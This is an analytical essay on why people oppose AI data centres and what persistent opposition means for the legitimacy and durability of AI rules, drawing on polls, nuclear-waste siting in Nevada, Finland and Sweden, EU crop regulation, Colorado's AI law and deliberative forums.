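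By autumn 2026 data centres had become less popular than almost every other kind of development. They came last of the ten developments in the poll by Public First and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), behind power plants and shopping malls. In a University of Virginia experiment, researchers randomly assigned 809 adults to judge a data centre, a distribution warehouse, a nuclear power plant or a landfill within ten miles of their home. *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers* (Cole, 2026) reports that people liked the warehouse most, followed by the nuclear plant, the data centre and the landfill. Only about 200 people judged each facility, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

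The researchers conclude that people who judge a data centre are really judging the AI industry, a view they repeat in the UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026). One of them told a radio reporter that people were "channeling that resistance into data centers" (Kutner (2026), in *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*). Their results support a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that people object to the data centre itself because it is a large building that will employ hardly anyone. Participants expected data centres to bring the fewest benefits to their town. A third of those who judged a warehouse mentioned jobs without prompting, always favourably. Only 15% of those who judged a data centre mentioned jobs, and a fifth of those mentions were sceptical.

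Distrust of the developers has better support. Participants rated data centre builders as the most opportunistic of the four, meaning the most likely to break promises, distort the facts and hurt the community to get ahead. General dislike of big technology companies can't explain this, because warehouses remind people of Amazon and were the most welcome facility. Masley makes the same point with polls in which only 5% of Americans strongly disapproved of Google, 7% of Microsoft and 8% of Amazon. But someone can like Google's search engine and still not trust the company to tell a county how much power it will need.

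Comparing AI data centres with ordinary ones isolates opposition to AI better than comparing data centres with warehouses, which also differ from them in jobs, power use and noise. Masley reports a poll in which AI data centres were meaningfully less popular than ordinary ones, but he notes that they are also much bigger on average, so people who care only about size would prefer the ordinary ones too. Researchers could settle whether AI itself matters by describing the same building to all participants, with the same water use, power demand and number of jobs, and telling half of them that it trains AI models and the other half that it stores medical records.

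### How much of it is about AI

Without that experiment, the reasons people volunteer are the best guide to their motives. In Gallup's poll, 14% of opponents expressed negative views of AI and 13% raised a specific concern about it. Depending on how far the two groups overlap, between 14% and 27% mentioned AI, so at least 73% did not. When Fox News asked opponents for their main reason, far more cited energy and water than AI. People may not know their own motives, but anyone who claims that a large majority secretly object to AI needs evidence that outweighs the reasons those people give.

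Only 8% of data centre opponents in Milltown's poll knew of one near their home. Axios takes this as a sign that data centres stand in for a wider anger about AI, but opponents may still be objecting to the data centres themselves. Questions about a new facility concern the future, and most people who would oppose a landfill next door don't live beside one either. Higher electricity bills can also reach people many miles from a data centre.

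The timing also suggests that attitudes to AI aren't the main cause. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, opposition to a local data centre rose by 12 points between spring and summer 2026, to 61%, while views of AI stayed stable. Stable views can't by themselves explain so fast a rise. The Spokesman-Review reports that in Virginia, which has more experience of data centres than almost anywhere, 69% of voters said in 2023 that they would be comfortable with a new one in their community. The newspaper says that share has since dropped sharply, even in regions far from the main cluster. Masley blames years of news coverage about water and power. The number of proposed centres also grew, which made a distant issue local for many people.

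Local disputes also involve people with different motives. Spotlight PA (2026) found residents fighting the same project because of light pollution, greenhouse gas emissions or a fear that AI threatens human existence. Better lamps would satisfy the residents worried about light pollution, but those who fear AI would probably oppose the centre in any town. A developer who hears all of them at one hearing may easily mistake them for a single group that keeps changing its objections.

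Attitudes to AI may still influence residents who never mention it. People put up with warehouses, power stations and landfills because they can see what they get in return. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) reviews interviews and focus groups in which communities often accept that modern life needs data centres but question whether the local benefits justify the local burdens. A resident who sees little use in AI has little reason to put up with a humming building, and may truthfully tell a pollster that the problem is the noise.

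## What persistent opposition means for the legitimacy and durability of AI rules

Governments can respond to opposition by writing rules for AI, but people may reject the rules too. Some will think a rule is too weak or too strict. Others will deny its legitimacy, saying that whoever wrote it had no right to decide for them.

Legitimacy can mean that people accept a rule or authority as rightful, or, in the normative sense, that it deserves their acceptance. Surveys can measure acceptance but can't settle whether it is deserved. Most white Southerners rejected the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, even though it deserved their acceptance. In the imaginary city that uses AI to screen housing benefit claims, residents could accept a system that doesn't deserve it, only because officials have hidden its mistakes.

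A rule is *durable* if it survives changes of government, new evidence and organised attack. Public acceptance helps, but durability also depends on how easily the rule can be repealed. An unpopular rule can last for decades if its opponents lack the votes to repeal it, while a new president can revoke an executive order, however popular it is. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued.

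### Say, process and results

Fritz Scharpf's *Governing in Europe* (1999) describes two sources of democratic legitimacy. *Input legitimacy* comes from people's say in a decision, and *output legitimacy* from results that solve their problems. In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which comes from how officials behave in the process between input and results, such as whether they work openly, follow their own procedures and answer for mistakes.

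A limit on the benefit system's error rate would improve its results, but it would not give claimants a say or an explanation when the system rejects them. Safety tests and caps on water use also fail to give the people affected a say or an explanation, so a government that adopts only rules of this kind should expect some opposition to continue even if every rule works.

Scharpf thought good results could partly make up for the public's lack of say in decisions, as they do for independent central banks. Schmidt argued that process works differently, because a bad one greatly reduces legitimacy while a good one adds little. Residents who discover that their county signed a secret agreement may turn against a data centre they would otherwise have tolerated, but well-run hearings probably won't make them like a project they think will ruin the neighbourhood.

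### Fair procedures and unwelcome decisions

The psychologist Tom Tyler is more optimistic about process. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 Chicago residents, and 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities legitimate reported breaking the law less often, and perceived legitimacy predicted their behaviour better than fear of punishment did. Among those who had dealt with the police or courts, fair treatment affected their opinion of the authorities more than getting the outcome they wanted did. They wanted to state their case to neutral, respectful officials who seemed to mean well.

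Having a chance to comment on a decision can make people think the procedure is fairer, even when their comments can't change the outcome. In a 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set students a work target. Students who could comment before the target was set thought the procedure was fairest, but those who could comment only afterwards still thought it was fairer than did those who couldn't comment at all.

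Much of this research consists of surveys, in which people who already like the police may remember being treated fairly. Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that nobody had yet established that fairer procedures make people obey the law more. In one field trial, Australian drivers thought better of the police after officers followed a courteous script at roadside breath tests, but a similar trial in Scotland made drivers less satisfied. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues (2019) found in a series of experiments that people's acceptance of a decision depended much more on whether they got what they wanted than on the procedure.

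Moral conviction limits the effect further. Linda Skitka, Christopher Bauman and Brad Lytle surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court upheld Oregon's assisted-dying law in 2006. People's moral convictions about assisted dying predicted whether they accepted the ruling, even after the researchers accounted for how legitimate people had considered the Court before the ruling. A fair hearing on AI judges might therefore satisfy people who resent not being consulted, but probably not those who think a machine must never sentence anyone.

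### Nuclear waste in Nevada, Finland and Sweden

The search for places to bury nuclear waste has long tested whether giving people a say in a decision makes it last. In 1982 the US Congress planned to compare several sites and build two repositories, so that no region would carry the whole burden. Five years later it told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada bill". The state's governor vetoed the site in 2002, but Congress overrode the veto.

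The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010. Congress soon stopped paying for the project, on which the government had spent about $15 billion. By early 2015, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had concluded that the design met nearly all the safety requirements, except mainly those for land and water rights. Nevada remained opposed, and the site is still unused.

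Opposition to the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository persisted after its opponents' objections had been only partly answered. When the licensing process stopped, nearly 300 technical objections from Nevada and others were awaiting a hearing. Nevadans also had a grievance about the decision itself that geological evidence could not address. Officials in Nye County, where the mountain is, supported the project, much as the village of Wolfenschiessen supported the Swiss repository that its canton refused.

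In 1987, Finland gave every municipality that might host a repository for spent nuclear fuel an absolute veto. Eurajoki had a policy against hosting one until 1994, but its council voted in favor by 20 to 7 in January 2000, and parliament ratified the decision by 159 to 3 the next year. The operator began a trial run in 2024, using canisters without spent fuel.

After protesters in Sweden disrupted test drilling in the 1980s, the nuclear waste company SKB asked municipalities to volunteer in 1992. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both. In 2009 it chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, over a site in Oskarshamn. Östhammar's council agreed in 2020, the government approved the project in 2022, and construction began in January 2025. The industry had promised investment worth up to 2 billion kronor, with about three-quarters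 going to the municipality that SKB did not choose. Residents could hardly see that as a bribe or a sign of danger, as some Swiss residents may have seen their compensation offer.

The Nordic successes owe something to the right to refuse, which SKB made credible by leaving places that refused. But the companies also ended up in places that already had nuclear power stations, where many people worked in the industry and spent fuel was in storage. Opposition faded in Eurajoki, while in Sweden SKB succeeded partly by moving to where there was less of it. Even with the veto, SKB still had to make its technical case. In 2018 a Swedish court questioned whether the copper canisters would resist corrosion, and SKB had to supply more evidence.

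A county can have a similar veto over a data centre, and a school district can refuse an AI tutor, but no municipality can keep out the effects of an AI model that everyone else uses.

### Modified crops in Europe

In 1998 the European Union stopped approving new genetically modified crops. The following year, several governments said they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing ingredients. The EU adopted those rules in 2003 and ended the halt in 2004 by approving a modified sweetcorn. After complaints from the United States, Canada and Argentina, the World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment.

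The law had met the governments' stated demand, and the EU's food safety authority kept finding individual genetically modified crops safe, but many governments still would not vote to approve them. The argument went on until 2015, when the EU let each country ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as land use, farming policy or economic effects. More than half of the member states did so. A government that wanted a ban no longer had to argue that a crop was dangerous, which scientists could dispute, and could instead give reasons that many of its voters held, such as not wanting their countryside farmed that way.

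New gene-editing techniques, which can make small changes without adding foreign genes, reopened the question. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that the existing law covered them. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament approved a new law that divides plants made with these techniques into two categories. The Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) summarises the law.

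| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Few changes, of types that conventional breeding could have produced | More extensive or complex changes |
| Approval | A check that the plant belongs in the category | Risk assessment and authorisation, as for older modified crops |
| Labels | On seed and other reproductive material | Full labelling and traceability |
| National bans on cultivation | No | Yes |
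| Organic farming | Not allowed | Not allowed |

A plant can't enter category 1 if its new trait is herbicide tolerance or the production of a known insecticide, the traits of the modified crops that Europeans argued about in the 1990s. The law therefore relaxes the rules for plants that resemble conventional ones but keeps the existing rules for the main targets of the earlier opposition. It will apply two years after it enters into force, according to Agriland's *Rules on new genomic techniques adopted by European Parliament*, so not before the middle of 2028.

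Public worry seems to have declined, although the evidence is poor. In a 2010 EU survey, 66% of people said they were worried about genetically modified ingredients in food. In 2019, 27% picked them from a list of possible concerns, which is a much stricter measure of worry. Supporters of the new law emphasised competitiveness, food security and crops that need less pesticide, so lawmakers may have acted because they saw new benefits, whether or not the public had become less worried. Europeans' opposition was also strongest where they could see what they were being offered. Throughout this period, they ate meat from animals raised on imported modified soya, and that meat needs no label.

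The strict rules have lasted for a quarter of a century, despite a trade ruling against them and many favourable safety assessments. Persistent opposition can evidently make a rule durable, but it can also make the rule hard to correct. Farmers who could have grown a safe and useful crop during those years were among those who lost out.

### The AI rules that majorities want

The public generally wants more AI rules than it has. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Average support for regulating AI was well above the middle of the scale in every country. Participants also chose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals, which differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to government or technology companies,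 and worked nationally or internationally.

People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time and those that put innovation first about 44%, a clear but not overwhelming gap of 12 percentage points. Many pairs of proposals didn't differ on this point, but when they did, people chose safety roughly six times in ten. The preferences for government over companies and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as strong, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. In China, the preference for safety was too small to distinguish from chance.

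Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach to regulating AI, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to the market, fits public preferences worst, even among Americans. They argue that rules closer to what people want are more likely to win compliance and trust, but their experiment measured preferences, not compliance or trust. Participants also didn't have to accept higher prices or slower medical research in exchange for safety.

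Americans support specific rules by larger margins. The table shows the February 2026 national results from the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

| Proposal | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on publicly distributed deepfakes | 86% | 88% | 89% |
| No deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 82% | 83% | 85% |
| A federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | 80% | 85% | 79% |
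| A treaty banning weapons that fire without a human command | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| A government test for new AI that makes critical decisions | 78% | 82% | 78% |
| A treaty to regulate large-scale AI | 77% | 82% | 78% |
| Government audits of AI already making critical decisions | 74% | 77% | 73% |

The pollsters recruited people from panels that anyone could join, and chose these proposals because earlier surveys had found majorities for them in both parties. The results therefore show agreement on these rules but not on AI policy generally. The earlier surveys also gave people arguments on both sides. In one that the Program for Public Consultation ran in the summer of 2025, people took seriously the argument that regulation could harm innovation, but majorities in both parties still favoured five domestic rules.

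Most voters also want the federal government to address AI regulation quickly. In May 2026, 40% called this extremely urgent and another 37% called it very urgent (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A ban on more advanced AI is less popular than labels or audits but still has many supporters. In a September poll by a communications firm, 58% of registered voters opposed companies building AI smarter than humans at nearly everything (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

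### How far federal policy departs from this

Congress has not passed a general law on AI, although a 2025 law against publishing intimate images without consent covers those made with AI. The federal government has put more effort into stopping states from regulating. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps. In December 2025, Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement saying that federal policy could override laws like Colorado's.

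None of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. States have kept legislating, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June.

It is unclear how much AI regulation Trump would accept. Speaking to Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026, he said AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation", but Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist" in place of "robust". If he rejects only international control, he could still sign a strict American law.

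Overriding state laws can be consistent with public opinion. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 52% of Americans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI and 15% wanted the states to, with the rest unsure. Only 8% thought the government had done too much. A strong federal law that replaced state laws could satisfy most of these people, but a federal order that removed state laws without replacing them would not.

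Bills in Congress fall between the two. In June, Kelley (2026) reported on a bipartisan draft in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. A later bill from the same two lead sponsors, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers concerning openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. One of the sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants the federal rules to be a minimum, so that states could keep stricter ones. Her party takes control of the House in January 2027.

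If most people want stricter rules, elections should eventually produce them, but voters may not know whom to reward. In the September poll that Labow reported, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, a larger share than trusted either one. Many people also doubt that public opinion has much influence. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) found that people in Colorado's most competitive congressional district estimated, on average, that federal politicians decide as most Americans would only 32% of the time. They were judging policy in general, but someone who believes this has little reason to think a new AI rule reflects what the public wants.

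### Colorado's law and the loss of a reason

Colorado shows that an AI law can fail to last even when nobody has solved the problem it was meant to address. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on AI systems that make important decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. It required companies to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination by these systems. The governor called for changes as soon as the bill became law, and after two attempts at reform failed, the legislature postponed the law to June 2026, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026).

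Colorado's governor set up a working group in October 2025, and the legislature adopted its proposed replacement for the state's AI Act almost word for word. The replacement removes the duty of care. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the new law instead requires companies, from January 2027, to tell people about automated decisions, keep documentation and respect certain consumer rights, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. Organised pressure led to the original law's repeal before it took effect, so it had no results that might have won it defenders, and nobody can say whether it would have reduced discrimination.

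A law can also lose its justification when someone solves the problem it was meant to address. Suppose a town bans a data centre only because of its water use, and the developer then installs a cooling system that uses almost none. If most residents also have other objections, a majority will still support the ban even though its stated reason no longer applies.

When courts review a rule, the reasons given for it may matter more than how many people support it. Under a principle the US Supreme Court set out in 1943, judges assess a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. An agency that justified a rule by concerns about water therefore can't defend it in court by citing noise. Legislatures usually have more freedom, because judges ordinarily uphold an economic law if there is any reasonable ground for it. An agency that expects people's objections to outlast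 one technical fix has good reason to state all of those objections when it adopts the rule, with evidence for each.

Legislators face the same choice when they require human decision-makers. A law that requires human judges because AI makes more mistakes should lapse when AI makes fewer, and legislators could specify in advance the error rate at which it would lapse and who will measure it. A lower error rate would not affect a law based on the principle that defendants are owed a human judge. Such a law would last longer, but its supporters would have to defend the principle openly, including to defendants whom an accurate machine would have acquitted. If they instead present their moral objection as a concern about error rates, they avoid that argument for a few years but lose it once AI makes fewer mistakes. The justification for a temporary measure, such as New York's one-year pause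 on data centre construction, has to last only as long as the measure.

### Asking citizens to deliberate

Deliberative polls are one way to give people a say and find out what they think after learning more. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them discuss the issue and question experts, and then survey them again. A control group answers the same surveys without deliberating.

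In Norway, researchers held a deliberation about government use of AI to place refugees, assign people to a welfare-to-work programme and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive overall after learning about these uses, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*. *Deliberation and AI Optimism* (Arnesen, Tai and Serban) also cites earlier research in which deliberation made people more optimistic about AI. Some of the original opposition must have come from not knowing enough, but people who agree to spend a weekend discussing AI may be unusually open to persuasion.

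Deliberation doesn't always win people over. In 2003 the British government organised a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops, called GM Nation?, and received more than 36,000 completed questionnaires. Because enthusiasts and opponents were the most likely to take part, the organisers also recruited 77 members of the public to study the subject over two weeks. As they learned more, their doubts grew firmer, though they also became more willing to see some benefits. The government approved one GM maize in principle in 2004, with conditions, and its maker abandoned it within weeks.

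The largest deliberations on AI have served a company, Meta, which worked with Stanford on a forum about AI chatbots for 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) reported that some opinions changed substantially and that participants in every country rated the event at least 8 out of 10. *AI Wearables*, also from the lab, describes two other forums on wearable AI devices, with 300 Americans and 250 Indians. Meta can change its products in response, but these participants had no power over any law.

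One deliberation did concern an actual law. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in Colorado's original AI act in October 2025. The control groups had 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Because the groups were small, comparing participants' percentages with the control group's afterwards has a margin of error of about 9 points nationally and 18 in Colorado, though comparing each person's answers before and after would narrow it. The governor's working group started the same month, and the legislature enacted its text.

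Timing also limited the influence of a Belgian exercise. Sixty randomly chosen citizens met between February and April 2024 to discuss AI and gave their recommendations to the government, but EU negotiators had agreed on the bloc's AI Act the previous December. Britain's data protection regulator came closer to acting on what citizens told it. In 2019 it helped commission two citizens' juries with 36 members in all. The jurors mostly preferred accuracy to explanations when AI diagnosed a stroke, but wanted explanations at least as much as accuracy in recruitment and criminal justice. In its guidance the next year, the regulator told organisations to fit their explanations to the setting.

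Averages can hide changes of opinion in opposite directions, so the organisers of a deliberation could also report how many opponents became supporters, how many supporters became opponents, and which objections each group named at the start. A government could promise to reply publicly to each recommendation by a fixed date, because without that promise people are heard but have no say in the decision.

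### How far policy should follow fear

Giving people a say is harder to defend when they are mistaken about the facts. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that people often focus on a vivid disaster and ignore how unlikely it is. Governments that follow such fears can make things worse, since precautions also carry risks. A hospital that bans an AI tool after one notorious error may miss more tumours. Sunstein wanted experts to compare the costs and benefits of each rule and elected politicians to make the final decision. He thought governments should respect people's values but not their factual mistakes, and should count fear as a harm if it persists after reassurance.

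Dan Kahan, Paul Slovic and two colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that values and facts are not so easy to separate. In their view, people's perceptions of risk express beliefs about what kind of society they want, so an expert who dismisses those perceptions as errors also dismisses the beliefs. Slovic had long argued that even counting deaths involves a choice of values. American coal mining became safer between 1950 and 1970 when measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but more dangerous when measured by deaths per worker. Measuring an AI system by mistakes per decision involves a similar choice, and a claimant whose group suffers most of the mistakes could reasonably prefer another measure.

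Sunstein answered that cultural values explain only some fears, and that a belief can express a person's values and still be false. For example, the claim that data centres raise electricity bills by 267% is false whatever values it expresses. Kahan and his colleagues also saw a danger in simply doing what the public wants, because a law based on one group's idea of a good society may impose that idea on everyone else. The two sides disagree less about correcting false figures than about how officials should respond to opposition that remains afterwards. It is unclear how Sunstein's method would count the complaint that the public was not consulted, unless people would pay to be consulted.

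Philosophers have had a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow argued that most people feel revulsion at sending a machine to kill, and that this gives us a reason to ban such weapons. He reasoned that what counts as respect depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of corpses, so ignoring a widespread convention shows disrespect. Duncan Purves and Ryan Jenkins objected that some conventions deserve no weight. For example, if a country at war asked its enemy to send only white soldiers, the enemy should not comply.

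Richard Dean accepts part of Sparrow's argument. If a nation believed that copper contaminated the soul, its enemy would have some reason to use ammunition without copper, even though the belief is a superstition. But that reason would disappear if copper ammunition ended the war sooner with much less suffering. Dean distinguishes symbolic respect, or following people's conventions, from the deeper respect for persons that makes their lives matter. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, he argues, saving those lives could easily outweigh the revulsion.

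Dean also doubts that the revulsion is as common as Sparrow supposes. In a 2021 international survey, about 61% of people opposed autonomous weapons, and two-thirds of those opponents (about 40% of all respondents) said that such weapons would cross a moral line. Agreeing with a statement on a list is weak evidence of revulsion.

Dean's argument is about respect, so it doesn't settle what a majority may vote for. Citizens can ban billboards because they find them ugly, without claiming that billboards show disrespect. But a ban on an AI tool that finds tumours would need a much stronger reason, because it could do people far more harm than a ban on billboards.
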